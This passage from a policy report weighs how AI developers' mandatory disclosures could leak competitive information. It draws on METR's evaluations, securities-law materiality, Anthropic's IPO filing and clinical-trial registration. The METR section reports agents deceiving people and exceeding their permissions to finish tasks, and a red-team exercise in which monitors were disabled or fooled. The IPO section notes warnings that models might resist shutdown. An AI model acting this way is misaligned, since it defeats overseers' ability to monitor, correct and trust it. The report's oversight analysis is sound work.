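- METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
- It collected cases of misbehaviour from published reports, its own tests and private reports from the companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.
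- It looked at how the companies monitored their agents. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an agent could disable or fool it.

A competitor can't tell from these combined findings which of the four companies had the strongest model, but a few findings apply to all four and so reveal something about each. METR wrote that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. Each company therefore learned that its three rivals had not adopted a design that would allow this.

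METR has also published findings about individual companies. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. Rivals can learn much about the companies' safeguards from these findings, but very little about the companies' lead over them.

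An outside reviewer can also judge evidence that the public never sees. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. After seeing additional non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and pointed to problems with its analytical rigour. The public learned of these problems without seeing all the evidence behind the report.

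Both kinds of work have been slow compared with the pace of AI development. METR examined the models in February and March and published its findings in May. It published its review of Anthropic's February report on 8 May and its review of the same section of the August report on 5 November. Delays like these are tolerable for judging a company's safety practices but would be too long for enforcing a pacing agreement.

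### The limits of relying on an evaluator

METR needs companies' consent for access, and a company that disliked a finding could refuse next time. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to models and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Not taking payment gives METR some independence, but it lacks a bank examiner's legal right to enter.

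*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposed sequel to New York's law that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit computing power. Companies couldn't then choose to stop cooperating with auditors, though a licensed auditor might have less technical skill than a specialist such as METR.

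An evaluator that works inside several leading companies is also the best place to steal information about the AI race. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Staff who move from an evaluator to a developer could take the same knowledge with them, so evaluators probably need rules on where employees may work next.

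The disagreement over what evaluators should publish is harder to resolve. METR thinks the public needs evidence on how often agents misbehave inside companies, whether those agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth. The first two questions are mostly about conduct, but an answer to the third would come close to showing how fast each company is advancing.

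ARI's reasons for requiring reports on automated research also support asking this question, but a published answer for each company would be very useful to rivals. An evaluator could give exact results to regulators and publish only a combined finding for the industry. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already described METR's work as serving both company risk management and government tracking of risk. If the industry finding were alarming, the public would probably need to know which companies were responsible, and the case for keeping each company's results secret would be much weaker.

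### Making separate reports safer together

Common forms would help because rivals learn nothing new from a second report that repeats the first. California and New York already come close to having them. Both states require the same seven items in every frontier developer's release reports, and their incident forms contain the same four questions. Their rules on safety frameworks differ slightly, since New York requires a developer to describe its approach "in detail". CSIS describes a consensus on safety frameworks, which gives some basis for a wider common form.

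California and New York each let their office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule. New York would still require developers to send its office copies of the federal reports at the same time. California would not, so its office might hear of fewer incidents, but one fewer office would hold confidential files.

The yearly incident accounts need more coordination. California's account might group incidents by type and New York's by month. If California lists one case of a model deceiving its developer and New York lists one incident in May, a reader who knows that a particular company had trouble in May may be able to link it to the deception case. If both states used the same categories and period, the second account would give the reader nothing new to match against the first.

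Common forms make companies easier to compare, which helps rivals as well as regulators. The answers to standard questions about compute or research automation should therefore go only to the authorities.

Publishing every developer's entries on the same date would hide most of what the timing reveals. In the example above, suppose the Commission updated its list once a quarter, adding every model notified since the last update. An entry on 1 April would then mean that training began between 18 December and 1 April. The rival's highest compute estimate would be about 43 times its lowest, compared with 54 times without the list and 18 times with a list updated promptly. The public would wait at most three months longer for an entry.

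A shared date is a bad idea for incident warnings, which other companies may need at once.

Someone also has to check what the reports reveal together. In 2013 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consider the mosaic effect, including what other information was already public, before releasing data. Frontier AI reporting has no equivalent check across jurisdictions. The California and New York offices must each leave trade secrets out of their yearly accounts, but neither law requires them to consult each other about what they plan to publish.

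If Congress passes one of the bills on frontier AI, it could give the job to the Commerce Department. Until then, the state offices could send each other drafts before publication, perhaps through the platform that Narayan suggests, and the European Commission could join under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewing office would need the drafts and a record of what is already public, but not the underlying reports, so a breach there would expose little beyond what was about to be published.

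## Materiality and periodic reports in securities law

Since Congress passed the main securities laws in the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish information their competitors can use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces those laws and puts most company filings on a public website. These rules are an obvious model for AI reporting. They also now apply directly to a frontier developer, because Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

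### What counts as material

Most duties in securities law cover only material facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on a takeover. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered any fact an investor might find important, because it worried that companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia.

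The materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where a company had publicly denied three times that it was holding merger talks when it was.

Suppose a developer believes that a model it is testing internally has a 30 percent chance of doubling the company's revenue and would otherwise leave it unchanged. The expected gain is 30 percent of current revenue. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. For a company of that size, the expected gain is about $20 billion a year.

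The total-mix test takes into account what investors already believe. If they had already assumed a 25 percent chance of success, the news would barely change their expectations.

| Chance of success investors already assume | Change in expected revenue when they learn it is 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | +30% |
| 10% | +18% |
| 25% | +4% |
| 50% | −13% |

SEC staff have allowed accountants to use 5 percent as a rough initial guide to whether an error in a company's accounts is material, but warned them not to rely on it alone. By that measure, the news would be material in every row except the third. But courts don't apply a formula, and the company would have to guess what investors believed.

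Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the same $20 billion would be about 5 percent of that. The same breakthrough could therefore be clearly material at Anthropic and borderline at Google, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

### When a company has to speak

A company doesn't have to report a fact just because it is material. In *Basic*, the Court wrote that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". A company has to disclose the fact if an SEC form requires it, if the company is trading in its own shares, or if silence would make something it has already said misleading. Listed companies in the EU have a broader duty to publish inside information as soon as possible. They can delay if publication would harm their legitimate interests, provided they keep the information secret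 and their silence doesn't mislead anyone.

American courts have accepted that a company may have good reason to keep a discovery from its competitors. In November 1963, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a rich body of ore in Ontario and kept the result quiet while it bought the surrounding land. In 1968, a federal appeals court found that the delay had a valid business purpose but objected to insiders buying shares in the meantime. An AI company that hides a promising training method until it has secured more chips is in much the same position.

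Large established companies must file an annual report within 60 days of the end of their financial year and a quarterly report within 40 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. Newly listed companies get 90 and 45 days, so Anthropic's first annual report should be due on 31 March 2027 and its first quarterly report in mid-May. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, which would lengthen the reporting lag.

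In periodic reports, companies must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their business. The SEC has said that "reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so a 30 percent chance could qualify. A company could still describe the trend or uncertainty in general terms, for example by saying that it expects new models to affect revenue.

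Between regular reports, a company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain listed events, such as a bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive or a major contract outside its ordinary business. Finishing a powerful model isn't on the list, so the developer in the example could stay silent until its next regular report, even if the news would double its share price.

In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the list. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay. The company describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. If the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and in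 extraordinary cases up to 60 more.

AT&T used this delay in 2024. It learned on 19 April that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T published the news on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim.

For a listed AI developer, the SEC's cybersecurity rule is stricter than California's law in one respect. If hackers stole a model's weights and the company judged the theft material, it would have to tell the public within four business days, while SB 53 would require no report unless the theft led to death or injury. But the SEC's definition covers only a company's own systems and the information in them, so it probably wouldn't cover a break-in by the company's AI agents into someone else's systems.

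### Redaction

Companies must attach some important contracts to their filings. They can black out a term if it is not material and they treat it as private. Before the SEC changed the rule, the second condition was that publication would probably cause competitive harm. Companies no longer need advance permission to black out terms, but SEC staff can ask for the full text.

A company cannot withhold a material contract term just because disclosing it would cause competitive harm. For example, if investors needed to know the delivery date in a contract for computing power to understand an AI developer's business, the developer would have to disclose it, even if rivals could use it to estimate when the next training run would start.

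In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), Boone, Floros and Johnson found that nearly 40 percent of companies going public in the United States redacted some information, and that those companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the first day's closing price. Investors may pay less when information is withheld, although the companies with the most to hide may also be harder to value for other reasons.

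### Why companies withhold news

Economists once puzzled over why companies hide anything from investors. If disclosure is free and truthful, investors will treat a silent company as average among the silent ones. The best of those companies then has a reason to disclose, which lowers the average of the rest, and this repeats until only the worst is silent.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia explained in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) why this process stops. Disclosure has a proprietary cost, such as the help it gives competitors, so a company discloses only if its news is good enough. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and disclosing it costs 10. A company worth x is valued at x − 10 if it discloses. If every company worth less than x stays silent, investors value a silent company at x/2. These values are equal at x = 20, so companies worth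 less than 20 stay silent. If the cost rises to 25, half of all companies stay silent.

In this version, only weak companies stay silent, because disclosure costs every company the same. In AI, the cost probably rises with the strength of the news, since rivals learn more from a breakthrough. If disclosure is free for companies worth less than 80 but costs the others 60, in one possible equilibrium the companies below about 43 and above 80 all stay silent, so investors and rivals can't tell the weakest from the strongest. A law that makes every company report removes that protection, and it affects the leaders most.

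There is some evidence that mandatory reporting also reduces innovation. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke studied European rules that make private companies publish their accounts. Countries set different size limits for exempting smaller companies, so the share of an industry's companies that must publish varies between countries. The researchers also used a German reform that took effect in 2007, when the government began fining companies between €2,500 and €25,000 for not publishing. Most private companies there had ignored the duty until then.

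In both comparisons, fewer companies innovated when more of them had to publish accounts. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned something from the accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss, and innovation became concentrated in a few large companies. A report on an unreleased model reveals much more than a set of accounts, so AI reporting could have a stronger effect. But the leading AI developers are already few and very large, and most of them already publish accounts. A government worried about an AI race might also see slower innovation at the frontier as a benefit.

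How often companies report may also matter. The SEC moved American companies to half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970, and *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu and colleagues, 2020) found that companies patented less after they began reporting more often. The paper's preferred explanation is that frequent scrutiny makes managers concentrate on short-term results, which is a different problem from disclosures helping rivals.

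### What Anthropic's listing disclosed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The SEC reviews such drafts confidentially. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must publish the statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October.

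The confidentiality didn't last until then. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) described the contents on 29 September, after Reuters had reviewed the prospectus. Bankers, lawyers and potential investors also handle such drafts, so the leak may not have come from the SEC.

Rivals could learn most from Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the October version. An amendment on 2 November filled it in with a total of $895.4 billion. Anthropic estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without a fixed commitment. The Tech Portal reports that nearly all of the commitments are for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

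Anthropic's IPO filing gave dates for some contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the filing on a deal with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI company, for computing power from Nvidia chips. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity had arrived, which it expected in December 2026. At $3 to $6 per chip per hour, that would rent roughly 700,000 to 1.4 million chips. Rivals can't tell how many would train models and how many would serve customers, but they now know when Anthropic expects a very large block of capacity, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose anything comparable.

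Between 1 January and 17 July 2026, other companies made 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. A private developer can't control what its listed suppliers and investors have to report.

The filing was much less specific about dangerous models. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down and might develop capabilities it would discover only after release. It also wrote that models' awareness of being tested was a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports a warning that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws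 that would be hard to detect.

These warnings describe what any advanced model might do, so competitors and regulators learn little from them about Anthropic's position. Under securities law, though, a company can't present something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. If Anthropic had watched an unreleased model resist shutdown in ordinary use, it might have to disclose that.

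The filing did reveal something about Anthropic's strategy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also reads the company as unwilling to slow down alone, beyond letting in embedded evaluators. Competitors interested in pacing could take this as confirmation that Anthropic would want them to slow down too, while those already racing would see a reason to hurry.

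They can't study OpenAI in the same way. It has moved its listing to the first half of 2027 and hopes to raise up to $20 billion privately before then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI can read Anthropic's accounts each quarter, while Anthropic has to rely on leaks and announcements to learn about OpenAI's. The race models discussed earlier assume that both sides learn the same things, so they are of little use for analyzing this situation. A disclosure rule that covered every large developer, listed or not, would end the imbalance.

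### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security work.

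This is the most direct kind of lead information, and no American AI law would have required Anthropic to publish it. Competitors learned when the run was meant to begin and that it would not begin before January. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month gap.

It is hard to say whether the delay was material. A six-week delay costs about 11.5 percent of a year's gain from the new model. If the model would have doubled Anthropic's revenue, the loss is about 11.5 percent of a year's revenue, which investors would surely want to know. If it would have raised revenue by a fifth, the loss is about 2 percent. Only Anthropic has a good estimate of which case is closer, and disclosing it would show rivals how strong the company expects the next model to be.

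Legal experts told NPR that a public company might hesitate to delay a risky model for fear of hurting its share price (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent to $99 after the delay was announced, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Shares move for many reasons, so one day's rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic also has unusual protection from its shareholders, since its founders hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes and a trust elects most of the board.

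### Where the investor's test fails

A reasonable investor cares about harm to the public mainly when it costs the company money. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so even if the accident destroyed a company worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, their expected loss would be $110 million, or 0.01 percent of that value. Under the reasonable-investor test, the company could reasonably treat the risk as immaterial.

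The test also leaves the first judgement to the company. In securities law, shareholders can later challenge that judgement by suing when the share price falls, and the SEC can bring its own case. People endangered by an AI model have no such claim and may never learn that the company considered the question. Companies sometimes disclose more than the test requires, though. After the cyber rule took effect, so many companies reported incidents they hadn't found to be material that in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to use a different part of the form.

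The greatest difficulty in applying materiality to AI is that material news is defined as news that would change what investors think a company is worth. For a developer whose value depends on its next model, much of that news is about its lead over competitors. A trigger based on share prices would force developers to disclose the facts that matter most to competition between them, and could miss a dangerous model that nobody expects to make money.

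### What an AI law could borrow

An AI law could keep the word "material" but define it from the viewpoint of a well-informed regulator instead of an investor. A fact would be material if it would significantly change the regulator's view of a model's danger to the public, given both the probability of harm and the number of people at risk. Companies would report such facts to the regulator in confidence. The law could also list a few events that companies must always report, as Form 8-K does, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting stolen weights or a dangerous new capability by deciding they weren't material.

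ARI's August blueprint for reporting on automated AI research comes closest to the securities model, with quarterly reports and four-day notices that follow its timetable almost exactly. The notices need confidentiality more than the quarterly reports do, because quarterly reports are filed whether or not there is news, while the filing of a notice itself reveals that something has happened.

Officer certification carries the least risk in a race between AI developers, because a signature reveals nothing about a model to competitors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify each annual and quarterly report and take responsibility for the controls behind it. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison. Requiring a signature gives a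 senior person a strong reason to ask whether the risk assessment was done properly.

California nearly adopted a version of this for AI. SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. Legislators removed the penalty of perjury before passing the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The White House accord borrows other parts of the same system, namely an outside auditor and a board committee.

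The SEC's confidential review may be just as useful. An AI developer could send a regulator its draft release report weeks before launch, answer questions, and publish the corrected version on the day of release. The SEC usually publishes its comments and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends, so outsiders can eventually see what the regulator questioned. An AI regulator could remove compute figures and training dates before publishing such correspondence. It would also need tighter control over who handles the drafts, since reporters had Anthropic's prospectus four weeks before the public did.

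## The dispute over when to disclose clinical trials

Companies that test new drugs on people have to list most of their trials on a public website, often years before they can sell the drug, and competitors read these listings. Between 2004 and 2006, drug companies asked to hold back the details most useful to rivals, while medical journal editors and the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every detail published at the start. Governments later passed laws that settled the question in different ways. Trial disclosure is probably the closest precedent for requiring AI developers to report on unreleased models, and there is some evidence of what rivals do with the information.

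### The editors' demand

A trial registry lists trials as they begin, so that a sponsor (the company or institution running a trial) can't later hide the ones that go badly. From February 2000, US law required sponsors to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Sponsors didn't have to register other trials.

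In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for withholding evidence about the effects of its antidepressant Paxil on children. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) quotes a 1998 company memo warning that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to say that a trial hadn't shown the drug to work. The same trial had found a higher risk of suicide among the young patients who took it.

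That September, the editors of 11 leading medical journals announced that they would no longer consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and sponsors of older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them. The editors, who make up the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), expected sponsors to complain that rivals would see their research plans, but argued in *Clinical Trial Registration* that greater public confidence in research would make up for this.

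The editors had no legal power, but they had leverage because sponsors wanted their results in journals that doctors read. Nobody has similar leverage over AI developers, who publish their own system cards.

### Five disputed fields

In April 2005, a WHO consultation agreed on 20 items that every registration should contain. Drug companies objected to the automatic publication of five of them.

| Field | What the sponsor must state | What a rival could learn | What other readers lose without it |
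|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific title | The treatment, the condition and the outcome | All three at once | A clear idea of what the trial is about |
| Intervention | The drug or other treatment, and how long patients receive it | Which product is in development, and how the company plans to use it | The ability to find other trials of the same drug |
| Target sample size | How many patients the sponsor plans to enrol | Roughly how large a benefit the company expects, since a small trial can detect only a large one | A way to see that the sponsor stopped early |
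| Primary outcome | The main measure, and when the sponsor will take it | The claim the company hopes to make | A way to see that the sponsor changed the measure after seeing the data |
| Key secondary outcomes | The other important measures | Other uses or risks the company is studying | A way to find every trial that looked for a particular harm |

For some trials, companies wanted to publish these items late or not at all. They proposed putting the items in escrow, a sealed store closed to the public either permanently or temporarily. Journal editors would see the items when a sponsor submitted a paper, or companies would show them only to the WHO.

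Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, thought that nobody outside could understand a trial without the five disputed items. Of the other 15, one is an identifying number and nine are administrative. The remaining five give only a brief title, the condition, the kinds of patient, the type of study and whether it is still recruiting. She also asked who would decide whether a company had a good reason for a delay, and when the delay should end.

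Some companies were already hiding details behind uninformative entries. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, complained of entries that gave the drug's name as "investigational drug". The editors adopted the WHO's 20 items and said they would treat uninformative entries as incomplete. But for a drug not yet on sale anywhere, they accepted a company serial number. Outsiders can learn little about a drug's chemistry from a serial number, but they can use it to find every trial of that drug, which they can't do with "investigational drug".

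### Copying a trial plan

In June 2005, the two sides met at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Content of a Clinical Trial Registry*. Alan Breier of Eli Lilly described a drug in a six-year programme, costing more than $100 million, of phase III trials, the large final trials before approval. If Lilly published the full plan at the start, he said, another company could copy it and perhaps reach the market first, while patients would gain nothing because no doctor could yet prescribe the drug.

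Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, answered that a company copying the plan would always be behind. He was right if the copy takes as long as the original. A rival that started six months later would have to finish the six-year programme in 8 percent less time to catch up. It might recruit patients faster, but it couldn't shorten a measurement that takes five years.

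Harold Sox, who edited another of the journals, thought six years was too long to conceal a data field. Researchers who combine the evidence on a treatment need to know about unfinished trials, because the results might change their conclusions.

Alfred Sandrock of the biotechnology company Biogen Idec suggested that sponsors describe unusual outcomes less exactly. For example, a sponsor could say it would measure the 12-month change in the size of certain brain regions using MRI scans, without explaining how it would make or analyse the scans. Readers would know what the trial measured, but a competitor couldn't easily repeat it. Sandrock added that outcomes in final-stage trials are usually standard, such as survival, and so hardly secret.

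Drazen asked the patients' representatives about a "lockbox", which would hold a trial's details so that someone could later check whether the sponsor had followed its plan. They generally accepted some limited form of it. Patty Delaney, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who had once taken part in a trial, doubted that it would work, because sponsors tell patients what a trial involves before asking for their consent, and patients can post the details online.

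The Institute of Medicine's *Developing a National Registry of Pharmacologic and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2006) reports that the workshop never discussed how long a "delay" would last or whether companies would have to meet objective criteria to get one.

### The WHO's decision

GSK's position narrowed as the dispute went on. Rockhold and Krall (2006), in *Clinical Trials Registration*, wrote that the company would delay disclosing only one field, for some early exploratory trials, and only with approval from Krall, its chief medical officer. They thought delays would be too rare to justify an escrow system, and suggested checking after 12 to 18 months how often companies had delayed disclosure.

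If companies needed a delay so rarely, both sides had a weaker case, because granting it would do little damage to the public record and refusing it would do little damage to the industry. Even a rarely used exception would have required someone to judge which trials qualified.

The WHO considered allowing delays in disclosure and, according to the Institute of Medicine, set up a group to work out how to advise on requests to withhold items until a specified date. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure in the first human trial of the drug TGN1412. After that, it was hard to defend keeping early trials off the public record.

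At a meeting in April, industry representatives argued that full disclosure would stifle innovation and make companies less likely to register trials. On 19 May the WHO announced that sponsors should register every trial, including early trials in healthy volunteers, before recruiting anyone. It would allow no delay in disclosing any of the 20 items. *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* notes that compliance was voluntary. Ida Sim, who managed the WHO project, and her colleagues called the arguments for delay "neither convincing nor compelling", according to Fernández-González.

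In *Do trialists endorse clinical trial registration?*, a survey of people who run trials, 53 percent opposed any delay in disclosing the five fields when they were commercially sensitive, and 31 percent supported one. Most supporters of a delay would have published the fields when the trial ended or when a regulator approved the treatment.

### Laws that allow some delay

In 2007 the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires sponsors to register most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The drug companies' international federation had proposed the same period in January 2005. Sponsors must also report results within 12 months of collecting the last data for the main outcome. The act doesn't cover phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a small number of people.

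The act let a company postpone publishing the results by certifying that the FDA had not yet approved the product. The results then came due 30 days after approval, so a company that never won approval never had to publish them. Medical devices got stronger protection. The registry receives the details of an unapproved device's trial but publishes them only after the FDA approves or clears the device, so trials of a failed device can stay hidden permanently.

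In 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services closed most of the gap for results by requiring sponsors to report them even for products that never win approval. A sponsor can still delay reporting, without the FDA's permission, by certifying that it is continuing to develop the product. The delay is limited to two years, so results are due at most three years after the trial's main data collection ends. Device registrations still get special treatment, though sponsors can now choose to publish them earlier.

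The European Union opened a new trials portal in January 2022. Sponsors apply through it for permission to run a trial, so the authorities have a record before the first patient enrols. The original rules let sponsors defer publication of many documents for up to seven years after the trial ended. In June 2024 the European Medicines Agency abolished these deferrals. It now publishes fewer documents, releases early the information that matters most to patients, and lets sponsors redact commercial secrets.

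| Rule | When the sponsor must register | What it can withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Journal editors, 2005 | By the first enrolment | Exploratory trials, if an editor accepts the reasons |
| Drug companies' proposal, 2005 | Within 21 days after enrolment begins | Any of the five fields for some trials, with no agreed time limit |
| WHO standard, 2006 (voluntary) | Before the first enrolment | Nothing in the 20 items |
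| US law, 2007 | Within 21 days after the first enrolment | Results until a product wins approval; registrations of unapproved devices |
| US rule, 2016 | Same | Results for up to two extra years; registrations of unapproved devices |
| EU portal, 2022 | Before the trial begins | Many documents, for up to seven years after the trial ends |
| EU portal, since June 2024 | Before the trial begins | Redacted passages |

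Neither American rule lets a drug company hide any of the five disputed fields, though the company can keep them private until the 21-day deadline, shortly after enrolment begins.

### Who complied

Registration grew quickly before Congress acted. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, contained 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a month after the editors' final deadline. The share of company records with a vague drug name fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, and all the vague names came from four companies. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, also found that companies left the main outcome blank in 24 percent of the 2,670 trials they registered in those months.

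Drazen and a colleague argued that because several drug companies had filled in every field, the others couldn't claim a commercial need to leave them empty. This is good evidence that full registration was commercially feasible, but it doesn't prove that disclosure would harm every company equally. A company testing a new kind of drug has more to lose than one testing a variant of an old one.

Sponsors had feared that registration would stifle competition, but when the editors reviewed their policy in 2007, they called the response overwhelming. *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) extended the requirement to preliminary trials, which editors had until then considered case by case. Sponsors registered 3,294 trials worldwide in 2004 and 23,384 in 2013, according to Viergever (2015).

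Companies and universities have done much worse at reporting results. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials with results due under the American rules. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 percent. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA hadn't fined anybody by then. It issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021.

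The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. The gap was even wider in Europe, where Goldacre and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2018 that commercial sponsors had posted results for 68 percent of the trials due on the EU's older register, compared with 11 percent for non-commercial sponsors. If fear of competitors were the main reason for not reporting, companies should have reported least. Lack of staff, interest and enforcement probably explains more of the missing results.

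### What rivals do with trial news

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied how drug companies respond when a competitor abandons a project. He looked at projects in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. He compared how often companies stopped their own projects after a competitor's failure with how often they stopped otherwise, allowing for the usual life cycle of a project.

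A rival's failure can give a company reason to continue its own trial or to stop it. Suppose a company needs another $30 million to finish a trial with a 30 percent chance of success, and success is worth $150 million if it shares the market with a rival. Continuing is worth $15 million on average after that expense. If the rival fails and the company would have the whole market, success might be worth $200 million and continuing $30 million. But if the rival's drug worked in the same way, its failure also suggests that the company's drug is less likely to succeed. If the company now puts its own chance of success at 12 percent, continuing would lose $6 million on average, and it should stop.

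Krieger found that the warning usually mattered more than the lost competitor.

| Failed project | Change in the rate at which other companies stopped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

When a project with a different technology failed in a market with little competition, the remaining companies became less likely to stop their own projects. Companies with more advanced projects reacted less to every kind of news. Krieger estimated that if companies had not learned from each other's failures, they would have run about 3.7 percent more quarters of phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

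These companies used the news to drop weak projects, which isn't the harm Breier predicted. But Krieger measured reactions to failures, not to registrations or successes, so his results can't show whether anyone copied a trial plan.

Some evidence suggests that companies learn from each other's new ideas. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that came later, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. This fits the industry's claim that innovators have the most to lose from disclosure, but rivals can learn about a new molecule from patents, conferences and journals as well as registries.

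The registration figures show no sign of the collapse in research that companies warned of. But the figures mostly reflect more sponsors obeying the rules, and a trial that a company never started for fear of being copied leaves no record. A collapse looks unlikely, though a smaller loss of unusual early projects is still possible.

AI developers might react more strongly than drug companies to news of each other's projects. Frontier developers sell similar products and train them in similar ways, so most of them resemble the companies that reacted most strongly in Krieger's study. If one developer reported that a large training run had failed because of the training method, its rivals could avoid wasting chips on the same method. A rule requiring reports on abandoned runs would therefore help competitors, even though the news is bad for the company that publishes it.

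### How AI development differs

A drug company usually applies for a patent on a molecule before testing it on people, and patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Rivals may therefore know about the molecule before the trial starts. Even if they copy the trial, they can't sell the molecule until the patent expires. Patents give the trial's design much less protection, which may be why companies fought over when to disclose outcomes and sample sizes.

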